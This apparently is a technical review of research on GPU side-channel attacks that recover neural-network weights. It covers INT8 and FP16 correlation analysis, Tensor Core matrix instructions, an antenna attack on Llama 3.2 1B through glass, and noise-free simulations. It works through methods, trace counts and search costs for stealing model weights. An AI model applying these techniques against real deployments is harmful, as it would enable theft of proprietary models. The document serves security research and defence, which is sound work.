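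These jumps can help the attacker tell neighbouring weights apart. Suppose the old sum is −20 and the input is 10. A weight of 1 gives −10, which flips three bits. A weight of 2 gives 0, which flips 29. A weight of 3 gives 10 and also flips 29 bits, so this observation can't separate 2 from 3. But if the old sum is −25, a weight of 2 gives −5 and a weight of 3 gives 5, which flip 3 and 28 bits. The crossing point moves as the old sum and the input vary, and each position gives the attacker another comparison between candidates. In FP16, crossing a power of two helps in a similar way.

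The first weight benefits much less because its old sum is always zero. Every positive weight then gives a negative sum for the same inputs, so the jumps reveal the weight's sign but not its size. With inputs of 1, 2, −1 and −3, a weight of 3 flips 2, 2, 31 and 31 bits, and a weight of 7 flips 3, 3, 30 and 30. The correlation between these two series is exactly 1. A weight of −3 flips 31, 30, 2 and 2 bits, and its correlation with either series is very close to −1. The attacker would learn the sign almost immediately but would need other inputs to find the size.

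### How many weights share a write

The difficulty of the attack depends mainly on how many unknown weights affect each new total. The candidates multiply:

| Unknown weights per write | Bits to guess | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 24 | about 16.8 million |
| 4 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

A layer doesn't always fill all four positions. With a colour image, the instruction multiplies the red, green and blue values of one pixel by their weights, and the code sets the fourth position to zero, which leaves three unknown weights. Layers with four or more input channels, which include most layers after the first, normally have four unknown weights per instruction.

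Horvath and colleagues give conflicting accounts of greyscale images, which have a single channel. When they introduce the instruction, they say it processes two input points, and so two weights, at a time. But their appendix says that greyscale convolutions tend to use only one position, and that their own experiment had exactly one weight per partial sum. The results fit the second account better, because the attack recovered the fourth and fifth weights of a kernel separately. Each account could be true of a different program, because TensorRT chooses among several implementations. Even with two weights per partial sum, the attacker would have 65,536 candidates, less than twice as many as in the FP16 attack.

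Recovering four weights together means testing 4.3 billion candidates instead of 256, which takes more computation and makes a high correlation by chance more likely. Among M unrelated candidates, the best will typically reach a correlation of about √(2 ln M / N) with N traces. The larger number of candidates doubles this figure, so the attacker needs about four times as many traces to restore the same margin. If 300,000 traces are enough for one weight, four weights together might take 1.2 million.

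The FP16 analysis ran at about 63 billion comparisons per second. At that speed, one graphics card would take about a month to test every possible value of a single group of four INT8 weights against 1.2 million traces of 32 points each. An organisation with thousands of cards could do this for some of the weights in a layer, but even a modest layer has thousands of groups, so a month per group soon becomes impractical.

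### The convolutional layer

For the INT8 experiment, Horvath and colleagues returned to the first layer of their EfficientNet-B0 network, with a single input channel. This made the attack considerably easier, because a network for colour photographs would have put three weights into each sum, producing about 475 times as many candidates as in the FP16 attack.

Collecting the traces took one day and aligning them took another, compared with 11 or 12 days in total for FP16. In the team's plots for the fourth and fifth weights, the true value reached key rank 0 using the Hamming distance, and they report that the Hamming weight also worked. According to their summary table, the most traces any weight required was 3 million, ten times the average. This might explain why Horvath and colleagues say in *Kraken* that BarraCUDA needed 300,000 traces on average and, in the next sentence, that it needed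 millions.

The analysis took five minutes per weight, which is surprisingly slow given that an FP16 weight took six minutes with 138 times as many candidates and often many more traces. The comparisons probably account for little of the five minutes, and the rest may be spent on tasks such as loading the traces.

The team counts 316 extracted parameters, but it is unclear what this includes. EfficientNet-B0's first layer has 32 kernels. With one input channel, each kernel would have nine weights, for a total of 288. The other 28 parameters can't be biases, because the team didn't recover any biases in INT8.

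The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether INT8 leaks more than FP16. The Orin Nano has a different chip and ran at 625 MHz instead of 920 MHz, and the team measured it at a different spot. INT8 probably does help the attack, because there are fewer candidates and neighbouring ones never round to the same sum. But nobody has run both formats on the same board with the same code structure, so the size of this effect is unknown. The INT8 attack also probably relied on the true values of earlier weights, as Qaiss and colleagues say BarraCUDA did. If so, 300,000 traces is the number needed to recover one weight when all the earlier weights are correct.

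### Larger batches

A GPU can process several inputs together as a batch. Products often use larger batches to save time, so the team repeated the attack with 16 inputs per batch. For this attack, 500,000 traces were enough, although collecting and aligning them took five days.

The increase is small because most of the extra work happens at different times. The first layer uses 512 threads for a single input and 7,232 for a batch of 16, about 14 times as many. But the GPU has eight processor blocks with four schedulers each, and each scheduler issues instructions to one warp of 32 threads at a time, so at most 1,024 threads can start an instruction together. A batch of 16 might therefore double the number of active threads, but the rest of the added threads only make the run longer. If the other threads cause most of the noise, doubling them would roughly double the number of traces needed,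 which is close to what the team found.

Larger batches could even help an attacker, because each trace then contains partial sums for 16 inputs, all computed with the same weights. An attack that combined these partial sums could get more information from each trace, but Horvath and colleagues left this for future work.

### Choosing zeros in a dense layer

To test a case with four weights per write, the team built a network with a single dense layer of 784 inputs and 512 nodes, for a total of 401,408 weights. Nearly every partial sum includes four new weights, but here the attacker chooses the layer's inputs directly. They can set three of every four inputs to zero and vary the fourth, which brings the search back to 256 candidates.

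All 512 nodes receive the same inputs, so one set of traces works for every node. If the attacker keeps the same position non-zero in every group of four, that set covers a quarter of the layer's weights, and four sets would cover the whole layer. At five minutes per weight, the analysis would take one graphics card almost four years. The alternative, guessing all four weights in each of the layer's 100,352 groups, would take more than 8,000 years at a month per group.

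Horvath and colleagues again needed 300,000 traces on average, and both leakage models worked. They plot the eighth weight of the first node as an example, which is probably an easy one. If the code takes the inputs in order, it is in the second group of four. With three zero inputs per group, only the fourth weight affects the sum before it. The last weight in the same position would have 195 others before it, and the attacker would need to get all of them right.

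An attacker can also control fewer of the inputs in exchange for testing more candidates. *Kraken* suggests setting only two inputs to zero and recovering the weights in pairs, with 65,536 candidates per pair. The other inputs can also be nonzero as long as they stay fixed. The three unwanted products then add the same unknown constant in every trace, and the attacker guesses this constant together with the weight. For three INT8 products, the constant lies between −48,768 and 49,152, which gives about 25 million combinations to test, compared with 256 for one weight alone and 4.3 billion for all four weights together. *Kraken* develops this method for a language model and notes that it also applies to integers, but its own INT8 experiments used zeros.

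### Zeros in deeper layers

In a deeper layer, the attacker doesn't choose the inputs directly, because they are the previous layer's outputs. Many of those outputs are zero, though, because ReLU sets negative results to zero and quantisation rounds small positive ones down to zero. Horvath and colleagues propose two ways to use these zeros.

The simpler way is to record many random inputs and keep only the traces in which the right values are zero. Suppose each value is zero half the time, independently of the others. A particular value is then the only non-zero one in its group of four in 1 out of 16 traces, so 300,000 usable traces take 4.8 million recordings. If only 30% of the values are zero, it takes about 16 million. The attacker can reuse the same recordings for all four positions in every group, selecting different traces each time. In practice, the channels of a network aren't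 independent. Some are almost never zero at the same time, so some weights in their group would take far longer to recover.

The other way is to design images that produce zeros where the attacker wants them. Once they know the first layer's weights, they can write each of its outputs before ReLU as a linear equation in the pixel values and solve for an image. ReLU makes this easier because it turns any negative value into zero, so the result before ReLU doesn't have to be exactly zero. This would need far fewer traces, but pixel values have limits, and each additional layer makes the equations harder to solve. Horvath and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this works for deeper layers.

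A more basic problem with both approaches is that they require the first layer's biases, which the INT8 attack did not recover. Without them, the attacker cannot calculate the layer's outputs and so cannot tell which are zero. For example, a sum of 1 becomes 0 after ReLU if the bias is −2, but 3 if the bias is 2. If the network has biases, the attacker would first have to find them some other way. The team has not demonstrated an INT8 attack on any second layer.

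In the third block, the code converts the finished integer sum to 32-bit floating point before adding the bias and applying ReLU. The bias is hard to recover because it is also a 32-bit floating-point number, with about 4.3 billion possible values, as many as a group of four INT8 weights. Horvath and colleagues considered searching that many values beyond their computing capabilities. But a kernel has just one bias, and a coarse search like the one Batina and colleagues used on microcontrollers might get close enough to make an exact search unnecessary. Whether a coarse search would work despite the noise of a GPU is an open question.

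### What the scale gives away

An attacker can learn a little about INT8 weights before measuring anything. Developers often choose the scale factor so that the weight with the largest absolute value just fits into the available range. If that weight is 0.635, a scale factor of 0.005 turns it into 127. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues point out that anyone who knows this method can infer that at least one weight is at the limit of that range.

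Their formula for the scale needs a small correction. They multiply each weight by

q = (2^b − 1) / max|W|

where b is the number of bits and max|W| is the size of the largest weight. With 8 bits, this turns the largest weight into 255, but signed INT8 only goes up to 127. The usual formula for signed integers has 2^(b−1) − 1 on top, which gives 127. The argument works the same way with either formula.

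This reveals less when more weights share a scale. The attacker knows that at least one of them is 127 or −127, but not which one. If all values from −127 to 127 were equally likely, this would reveal about 3.9 of the 72 bits in a group of nine weights, 2.2 of the 256 bits in a group of 32, and almost none in a group of several hundred, where an extreme value would probably turn up anyway. Trained weights tend to cluster near zero, which makes extreme values rarer and the information somewhat more useful. Horvath and colleagues claim that an attacker who knows the block size has "knowledge of each block's weights", but their argument only supports knowledge of one value per block.

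The attacker can still check their results without more measurements. If a kernel has its own scale and none of its recovered weights is 127 or −127, at least one of them is wrong.

After recovering the integers, an attacker still needs the scale to work out the original weights. From 3 and −2, the attacker can tell that the original weights had a ratio of about −1.5, but not whether they were 0.015 and −0.01 or 0.3 and −0.2. The team doesn't report recovering any scale factors. In a network that uses only ReLU and has no biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number wouldn't change which answer gets the highest score. With biases it could, because they would no longer be in proportion to the sums.

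## Matrix instructions on the Tensor Cores of the Orin Nano and the RTX 4090

Both BarraCUDA attacks targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores. Larger networks do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, separate units that multiply small matrices much faster. The Orin Nano has 32 of them, four in each of its eight processor blocks. In *Kraken*, the March 2026 follow-up to BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues recovered INT8 weights from a convolution running on these units, which they say nobody had done before. They had much less success looking for a language model's weights in the signal from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, with an antenna up to a metre away.

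A Tensor Core adds up more products before it writes a partial sum, so more unknown weights enter each sum. It also writes 128 partial sums at once. Groups of these sums depend on the same weight, and an attacker who predicts a whole group together gets a stronger signal than from any single sum, even though writing so many at once seems to add a lot of noise.

### One IMMA instruction

The convolution used an instruction called IMMA.16816.S8.S8. S8 stands for signed 8-bit integers, and 16816 stands for the dimensions 16, 8 and 16. The instruction produces a result with 16 rows and 8 columns, and each entry is the old partial sum plus 16 new products:

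d_ij = c_ij + a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_i16·b_16j

Here a is a 16×16 matrix of inputs, with each row holding the inputs for a different position of the kernel on the image. The 16×8 matrix b holds the weights, with one column for each of eight kernels. For example, the entry in row 3 and column 5 of the result belongs to the fifth kernel at the third position.

All 32 threads of a warp execute the instruction together. Each thread supplies some of the inputs and weights from its own registers and receives four of the 128 results, each in a 32-bit register. The instruction computes 2,048 products, compared with 128 when a warp executes IDP.4A.

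Only the 128 finished totals reach the register file, the bank of registers that the earlier attacks also targeted. If all 16 positions hold unknown weights, each total depends on 128 bits, far too many to guess. The convolution in the experiment was easier to attack because its code loaded only four weights from each kernel per instruction, so each total depended on only 32 unknown bits. Each kernel had nine weights, so it needed at least three instructions and left at least three partial sums in the registers.

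Guessing 32 bits was still too much, so the team set three of every four inputs to zero, as in the earlier dense-layer attack, which left 256 candidates. Since the instruction multiplies each row of inputs by weights from eight kernels, the same traces isolate one weight in each kernel. Horvath and colleagues don't describe the images they used, and it isn't obvious how to isolate the same weight in all 16 rows at once. Neighbouring kernel positions overlap, so a pixel under one weight at one position can fall under another weight at the next.

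### The sums inside the unit

The attack would be easier if it could target sums inside the Tensor Core before all the products are added, because a sum of two products depends on only two weights. Horvath and colleagues say that these sums could also be attacked but that exactly how they are calculated is unclear, and they leave this for future work.

Since 2025, other researchers have worked out much of the answer for floating-point instructions, although for different reasons. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why the same network gives slightly different results on different GPUs. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) wanted to let auditors check a GPU's work on an ordinary processor.

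Both teams fed the hardware chosen numbers and looked at the output. For example, they could make one product huge, another its exact negative and all the others tiny. Rounding erases any tiny product that the hardware adds while the total is still huge, but those added after the huge pair cancels remain in the output. Moving the huge pair to different positions and checking which tiny products remain shows which products the hardware adds together.

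Xie and colleagues tested the RTX 4090, the same card that Horvath and colleagues used for the language model. They also modelled the same instruction, HMMA.1688.F32.BF16, which adds eight products to a 32-bit floating-point accumulator. It works as follows:

1. The unit multiplies the eight pairs of numbers exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the old sum.
3. It shifts the other numbers to line up with that exponent and cuts off everything beyond 24 fraction bits.
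4. It adds all nine numbers exactly.
5. It converts the total to 32-bit floating point, again cutting off the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Their model matched the hardware bit for bit in over a million random tests per instruction, apart from some codes for invalid results in other instructions. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found the same structure on two other cards of the RTX 4090's generation. They also found that the unit doesn't normalize a product's exponent before adding it. On an older card, the V100, adding the same two tiny products to 2.25 gave different totals depending on whether 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5 or as 1 × 2.25. The newer cards don't normalize products before adding them either, so an attacker who wants to predict the exact bits has to model the weight and the input separately, not just their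 product.

On Ampere, the Orin Nano's generation of GPUs, an instruction that adds 16 floating-point products works in two stages. Badash and colleagues found that the hardware adds the first eight products to the old sum, then adds the last eight to the result, so there is an intermediate sum after eight products. If the code uses two eight-product instructions instead, as Khattak and Mikaitis saw on their Ampere cards, the same sum appears in an ordinary register. Hopper, the next generation of data-centre GPUs, adds all 16 products and the old sum in a single stage.

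An attacker can use these models to predict what the hardware writes to the register, but not to learn how it adds the numbers within a stage. Because that addition is exact, every order gives the same output, so testing the output can't reveal the order. The circuit might add the numbers in pairs without ever holding a running total.

How the Tensor Core adds products is harder to determine for INT8 than for FP16. INT8 sums are exact at every step, so the output is the same whether or not the unit adds in stages. None of the three models covers IMMA, the INT8 matrix instruction, either. The INT8 calculation therefore remains as unclear as Horvath and colleagues say, and finding the partial sums inside the unit would probably require physical measurements.

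Even the register file may not remain a reliable target. According to *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, some of NVIDIA's newest GPUs have a separate Tensor Memory, and programs need another instruction to copy data from it into ordinary registers. Khattak and Mikaitis used the matrix instructions that work with this memory on the B200, a data-centre GPU. An attack on such code would have to look for leakage in the Tensor Memory or wait until the data is copied to registers, by which time the sum may include many more weights.

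### Predicting 16 results together

In an IMMA instruction, each weight meets 16 different inputs, one from each row. It therefore affects 16 of the 128 results, and the threads write them at about the same time. BarraCUDA would have predicted the bit flips in one of these results and treated the other 15 as noise. The new warp-level model adds up the flips in all 16:

P = HD(old_1, new_1) + HD(old_2, new_2) + … + HD(old_16, new_16)

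The attacker then correlates P with the traces as before. They still test 256 candidates for each weight, because all 16 terms contain the same unknown weight.

The table shows the calculation for four of the 16 rows, with made-up values and a true weight of 3.

| Old sum | Input | New sum, weight 3 | Bits that flip | New sum, candidate 4 | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
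| 7 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| Total | | | 12 | | 9 |

The probe picks up the combined effect of all four writes. An attacker who models only the first row predicts 5 flips, but the other rows add 7 more, and because this number changes from trace to trace, it acts as noise. An attacker who models all four rows predicts all 12 flips, so the other 7 become part of the signal.

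The formula from Brier and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the benefit of predicting 16 results instead of one. The instruction writes 128 results of 32 bits each. If all the bits were random and independent, correctly predicting one result would give √(1/128), or about 9%, of the correlation from correctly predicting all 128. Predicting 16 would give √(16/128), or about 35%. The correlation would be four times as high, so the attack would need about one sixteenth as many traces.

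Predicting the 16 results together works only because they share a weight. If each depended on a different unknown weight, the attacker would have to guess 16 weights at once. The attacker also needs to know which inputs the GPU processes together, which the team worked out from the compiled code. The remaining 112 results depend on other kernels' weights and are still noise in the model.

### Combining several moments

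A convolution also uses each weight many times in succession as the kernel slides across the image. In the experiment, 512 threads in 16 warps computed the first layer, with four warps on each of the four processor blocks in use. The four warps on a block used the same weights but different inputs. A single trace from one block therefore contains at least four moments when a given weight affects 16 results.

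Horvath and colleagues combine these moments in what they call a higher-order attack. For two moments x and y, they add the two warp-level predictions:

P_comb = P_x + P_y

They also merge the two measured samples into one number,

t_comb = (t_x + t_y)²

and calculate the correlation between P_comb and t_comb. More moments can be added in the same way.

The name comes from attacks on masked cipher implementations. Masking splits a secret into random parts, and the leakage of any one part reveals nothing about the secret, so the attacker has to combine several. Here each moment leaks the weight by itself, and combining moments only reduces the number of traces needed.

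It's less clear why Horvath and colleagues square the sum. They say only that it worked best in their experiments. Suppose the summed sample is μ + ε, where μ is its average and ε is the part that varies. The square is μ² + 2με + ε². The middle term still rises and falls with the signal, but if μ is zero it disappears, and with symmetric noise the correlation would disappear too. Squaring can therefore work when μ isn't zero, but there is no obvious reason for it to beat the plain sum.

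If each moment leaks equally and the noise at each is independent, combining three moments should cut the number of traces needed to about a third. But a measurement at one place on the chip doesn't pick up every moment, which limits how many are useful.

### All 288 weights of the first layer

The test network had two layers, each with 32 kernels of 3×3 INT8 weights. Horvath and colleagues attacked the first layer and recovered all 288 of its weights, one at a time. The Orin Nano's GPU ran at 920 MHz instead of the 625 MHz in BarraCUDA. Every active processor block leaked weights, but some leaked only a subset. In the best reported case, combining three moments brought the eighth weight of the first kernel to key rank 0 after just over 10,000 traces.

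Horvath and colleagues give two conflicting averages for the number of traces needed, both apparently for the new attack. They write that the warp-level model improves on BarraCUDA, "requiring only 300 k traces on average". In the next sentence they say that 100,000 traces are enough on average, compared with "millions" for BarraCUDA.

One possible explanation is that the 300,000 is BarraCUDA's average for INT8, which was the same number. The warp-level model would then need a third as many traces, which is close to the formula's prediction of a quarter. BarraCUDA modelled one of the 32 accumulators that a warp writes with IDP.4A, whereas the new model covers 16 of 128, or one in eight. That should double the correlation and so cut the number of traces to a quarter. If 300,000 is instead the figure for the new attack, its average is no better than BarraCUDA's.

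"Millions" fits only BarraCUDA's harder cases, so comparing the new average with it overstates the improvement for a typical INT8 weight at least tenfold.

Even the threefold improvement may not be due to the new model alone, because the two attacks used different instructions and clock speeds, and the Tensor Core code did more work at once. Horvath and colleagues don't report running the old and new models on the same traces, which would isolate the effect of the model. They also attacked only the first layer, where they could choose the inputs. They conclude that even convolutional networks remain hard to attack because the attacker has to choose the inputs.

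### Eight bfloat16 weights at once

For the language model, Horvath and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with about a billion weights. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Horvath and colleagues targeted the three weight matrices that the first layer multiplies by the embeddings, W_q, W_k and W_v (for query, key and value).

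The weights are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. It covers about the same range as 32-bit floating point but is less precise than FP16. The GPU multiplies the matrices with the HMMA instruction described above.

| | Convolution on the Orin Nano | Llama 3.2 1B on the RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | IMMA.16816.S8.S8 | HMMA.1688.F32.BF16 |
| Weights and inputs | INT8 | bfloat16 |
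| Accumulator | 32-bit integer | 32-bit floating point |
| Results per instruction | 128 | 128 |
| Unknown weights per result | 4 | 8 |
| Bits to guess | 32 | 128 |

The wider accumulator largely removes the rounding problem that the FP16 attack had on the Jetson Nano. The sum has 23 fraction bits and the weights have only seven, so neighbouring candidate weights usually give different sums.

But each result depends on eight weights. The attacker can choose which tokens to send, but each token's embedding is fixed, so they can't set seven of its numbers to zero while varying the eighth.

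### One product and a remainder

To attack one of the eight weights without zeros, Horvath and colleagues propose the fixed-input method that they also suggest for INT8. They split the sum into one product and a remainder:

s = w_8·x_8 + (w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_7·x_7)

With the first seven inputs fixed, the part in brackets is an unknown constant that the attacker guesses together with w_8. The constant is a single 32-bit number, however many weights it contains. Two 16-bit weights also total 32 bits, so guessing the constant instead of the individual weights makes the search smaller when it contains three or more weights.

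The attacker then repeats this for the other weights. Once they know a weight, they can calculate its product with any input, so the input to that weight no longer has to stay fixed.

The constant has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues count 5,106 candidates for the weight, which is about 12.3 bits. Together that makes 22 trillion combinations, or 44.3 bits, which they give as 44 bits.

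The paper's count of 5,106 values doesn't match its stated range, which puts the magnitude of every first-layer weight between 10^−10 and 1. Bfloat16 has 128 values for each power of two, and a direct count, including both signs, gives 8,520 values in that range but exactly 5,106 between 10^−6 and 1. The exponent in the paper is therefore probably a typo. If the stated range were right, the search would grow to about 45 bits.

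The bit-accurate models show a small flaw in the split. Suppose each of the seven fixed products is 2^−25, so the constant is 7 × 2^−25. If the varying product is 1, adding the constant and cutting the result to 23 fraction bits gives 1 + 2^−23. But the Tensor Core aligns each product with the largest one and cuts it to 24 fraction bits before adding, so it drops all seven fixed products and returns exactly 1. If the varying product is much smaller, it keeps the seven products, so the remainder is not quite constant. The error is usually only in the last bit or so, but near a power of two it can flip many bits. An attacker might tolerate this, given how noisy the measurements are.

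Searching 44 bits is feasible but slow. BarraCUDA's FP16 analysis ran at about 63 billion comparisons per second. At that speed, one graphics card would need 16 days to test 22 trillion combinations against 4,000 averaged traces, even at a single moment in the trace. With so many candidates, the attack would also need about 3.6 times as many traces to keep the same margin over chance correlations.

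Horvath and colleagues argue that the attacker may not need many weights. Developers often adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so only the additional weights are secret. But even a LoRA update of rank 8, a common size, has 32,768 weights for a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns. At 16 days per weight, extracting them would take one card over 1,400 years, or a thousand cards well over a year.

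The bigger obstacle is holding seven inputs fixed while varying the eighth. With fixed embeddings, this is no easier than setting the seven to zero. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might force the remainder to a constant by disturbing the chip with a laser, but they doubt this is practical. Otherwise, they say, the attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Core. The 44-bit estimate therefore covers only the computation for the search, and nobody has yet shown how to collect the traces it needs.

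### A metre away, through glass

The heatsink on a desktop card like the RTX 4090 makes it awkward to measure close to the chip, and removing it may cause the card to overheat. Horvath and colleagues therefore used an antenna at 25 cm and 100 cm. They treated the GPU's 2,565 MHz clock signal as a radio carrier whose strength varies slightly with the data, much as an AM radio signal varies with sound.

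The first check for leakage was a fixed-versus-random test, which detected a change to a single weight in W_q or W_k with 300,000 traces. In the W_k test, and in a similar test of the inputs, the card processed many copies of the same input at once. This probably helped detection, because identical computations produce identical bit flips. A real service would be handling different requests.

For the extraction test, the antenna was 100 cm from the chip, with a sheet of glass in between. The team recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the traces for each input, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 22.

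They did not use the 44-bit search. Instead, they assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven of the eight weights, which left only the 5,106 candidates for the last one. They report one example from each matrix:

| Matrix | Key rank of the eighth weight |
|---|---|
| W_q | 0 |
| W_k | 4 |
| W_v | 11 |

The attack therefore found the correct weight in one case out of three. In the other two, 4 and 11 wrong candidates ranked higher.

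The ranks are still good evidence that the weights leak at this distance. By chance, a weight would reach rank 11 or better about once in 425 attempts. The evidence would be stronger if Horvath and colleagues said how they picked the three examples. They write that multiple weights reached low ranks but don't say how many they tried.

Distance clearly affected the results, as 1 million traces at 25 cm without glass gave better results than 2 million at 100 cm with glass. The team expects more traces to improve the results further.

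Horvath and colleagues call all of this a far-field attack, meaning the antenna was far enough away to pick up radio waves rather than the local magnetic field. The usual formula for the boundary is 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of 12 cm, that is about 1 cm. But they acknowledge that something other than the chip may be radiating. If it were 25 cm long, such as part of the circuit board, the boundary would be about a metre. This affects the name more than the result, since the signal reached the antenna either way.

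The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept and says that exploiting the leakage is "not yet practical". Coarser information is much easier to get from the same signal. For example, an eavesdropper can count the tokens the model generates because each one shows up as a separate burst.

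## FP16 accumulation across whole trained networks, simulated without noise

The attacks on Nvidia's chips reached at most two layers of a network, and they relied on random weights, chosen inputs or knowledge of the neighbouring weights. Qaiss and colleagues, some of whom also worked on BarraCUDA and *Kraken*, used a simulation to test whether an attacker with perfect measurements could recover every layer of a trained network in FP16. Even with the exact number of flipped bits at every step, 150,000 traces weren't enough to recover every weight of a small image classifier, but about 5,000 were enough to make a copy that classified images as well as the original.

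### An attacker with perfect measurements

The simulation runs the network on an image and records one number for each weight, either the Hamming weight of the new partial sum or the Hamming distance between the old sum and the new one. These numbers replace the physical trace and contain no noise, timing errors or activity from other threads. The basic version records them at only one of the many positions the kernel takes on the image.

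The attacker then runs the usual correlation analysis on FP16 candidates between about −5 and 5. If several candidates tie, the software picks the numerically largest. The attacker must use their own earlier guesses for the previous partial sum and for the inputs to deeper layers, so mistakes can spread.

The main target was a publicly available network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. It has six convolutional layers, two dense layers and about 550,000 weights, and it classifies 84.45% of the test images correctly. After each convolutional layer, batch normalisation rescales the outputs using four stored numbers per channel. Qaiss and colleagues didn't try to recover these 1,792 numbers, so the attack in effect assumes the attacker already knows them.

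For comparison, the team simulated the same kind of attack on the AES cipher and recovered the full key with fewer than ten traces. AES combines each key byte with a known input byte and looks up the result in a table designed to scramble it, so even a slightly wrong guess soon gives a very different prediction. A convolution only multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a sum close to the correct one.

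The attack needs thousands of traces because many candidates predict nearly the same signal on nearly every image. Without this similarity, about five traces could in principle single out one of 35,330 candidates, since the Hamming weight of a random 16-bit value carries about 3 bits of information.

### When a product disappears

To add two floating-point numbers, a processor lines up their exponents by shifting the smaller number to the right. It then adds them and rounds the result to the ten fraction bits that FP16 can store. The further it shifts the smaller number, the more of that number it rounds away.

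Suppose the weight is 0.0625 and the input is 0.15625. The product is 0.009765625, or 1.25 × 2^−7. The table shows the result of adding it to four different sums.

| Old sum | Exponent gap | Product in ULPs of the sum | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 1.009765625 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 8.0078125 |
| 16 | 11 | 0.625 | 16.015625 |
| 32 | 12 | 0.3125 | 32 |

When the sum is 1, the product is added exactly. At 8, rounding removes a fifth of the product. At 16, the product is more than half a ULP, so it rounds up to one ULP. At 32, it is less than half a ULP, so the sum doesn't change.

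Qaiss and colleagues write that a product no longer affects the sum once the gap exceeds 10. This is true of hardware that cuts off the extra bits. With rounding to nearest, a product at a gap of 11 can still change the sum by one ULP, as in the third row. At a gap of 12 or more, a product with the same sign as the sum never changes it.

An attacker learns little from an unchanged sum except that the weight is small. In the last row, every weight between about −0.05 and 0.1 would leave the sum at 32, and that range contains 22,734 of the 35,330 candidates. The negative limit is closer to zero because FP16 values are closer together just below 32 than just above it.

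Neighbouring weights become indistinguishable long before the product disappears. If a weight has exponent e_w, the next FP16 value is 2^(e_w − 10) away, so with input x the two exact sums differ by |x|·2^(e_w − 10). A new sum with exponent e_s has a ULP of 2^(e_s − 10). When the difference is smaller than this ULP, the chance that the two sums are still different after rounding is roughly

|x| · 2^(e_w − e_s)

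With an input value of 0.5, a weight of 0.05 (exponent −5) and the adjacent FP16 weight give different partial sums on 1/64 of inputs when the sum is between 1 and 2. This fraction is 1/256 when the sum is between 4 and 8. On all other inputs the two weights collide, meaning they give the same partial sum.

Partial sums also tend to grow as a kernel's products are added up. If the products behave like random steps, the sum of 1,024 of them is typically about 32 times as large as one product, which adds five to the exponent gap.

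Qaiss and colleagues measured collisions on 10,000 inputs, comparing each weight with whichever of its two neighbours collided more often. On average, rounding the product alone caused a collision on about 25% of inputs. At the second weight of a kernel, the total collision rate was about 50%, and the addition caused roughly half of those collisions. Late in long kernels, the total rate approached 100%.

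Without noise, recovery is still possible at a collision rate of 99%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 still give different sums, and one of those may be enough to rule out the neighbour. More traces therefore keep helping, as long as the inputs to the weight vary enough.

### One rounding or two

Qaiss and colleagues count collisions in the product and the sum separately, and their worked examples round the product before adding it. The Jetson Nano's HFMA2 instruction adds the exact product to the old sum and rounds only once, so some of the collisions they describe wouldn't happen on that chip.

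Rounding the product can cause a collision when the two significands (the "1.fraction" parts) multiply to 2 or more, because FP16 values are twice as far apart above the next power of two. For example, multiplying the neighbouring FP16 values 1.7509765625 and 1.751953125 by 1.25 gives 2.188720703125 and 2.18994140625, which both round to 2.189453125. The product of the significands reaches 2 more often when the weight's significand is large, and Qaiss and colleagues found that such weights also collide more often.

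Suppose the old sum is −2. If the processor rounds the product first, both weights give a new sum of 0.189453125. HFMA2 would give 0.188720703125 for one and 0.18994140625 for the other, so the attacker could tell the weights apart.

This advantage depends on the old sum cancelling most of the product. If the new sum is at least as large as the product, its ULP is at least as large too. In that case, rounding the product first slightly shifts the points where the sum jumps to the next FP16 value, but neighbouring weights collide about as often either way. At the first weight, where the old sum is zero, rounding once or twice gives the same result.

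The simulated collision rates should therefore be about right for HFMA2 in long kernels, but somewhat too high near the start of a kernel, where sums are small and cancellation is more common. This doesn't change the main finding, because most collisions occur late in long kernels.

### Why the Hamming distance works better

Two different sums can still produce the same signal, and this happens more often with the Hamming weight. Suppose two candidates give sums one ULP apart. Adding one ULP flips the last 0 in the binary number and every 1 after it. If the smaller sum ends in 01, as a quarter of all numbers do, the larger ends in 10 and has the same Hamming weight.

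With the Hamming distance, the result also depends on the old sum. If the old sum ends in 01, one candidate flips neither of the last two bits and the other flips both, so their predictions differ. If it ends in 00, each candidate flips one bit and they tie. Assuming the old bits are random, the two distances are equal only about 15% of the time.

There is probably a second reason. When a product is small, most bits of the new sum are the same as in the old one. These bits add to the Hamming weight for every candidate, so the predictions all rise and fall together from image to image. The Hamming distance ignores bits that didn't change, so more of what it counts differs between candidates.

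In the simulation, the attack needed about 5,000 traces with the Hamming distance and 20,000 with the Hamming weight to match the original network's accuracy. BarraCUDA's measurements showed no clear advantage for the Hamming distance, so the simulated advantage may not carry over to every chip.

### Signs and exponents

Correlation is not affected by a constant difference between two predictions. For FP16, this can hide the size of a kernel's first weight and the sign of all its weights.

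First weights that differ only in their exponents, such as 3 and 6, are nearly tied in FP16. To measure how nearly, Qaiss and colleagues compared the true first weight with the best-correlating candidate of this kind in four layers. The two Hamming weights differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98% of cases. In the first dense layer, they differed by exactly 1 in 92% of cases, which is close to a constant offset.

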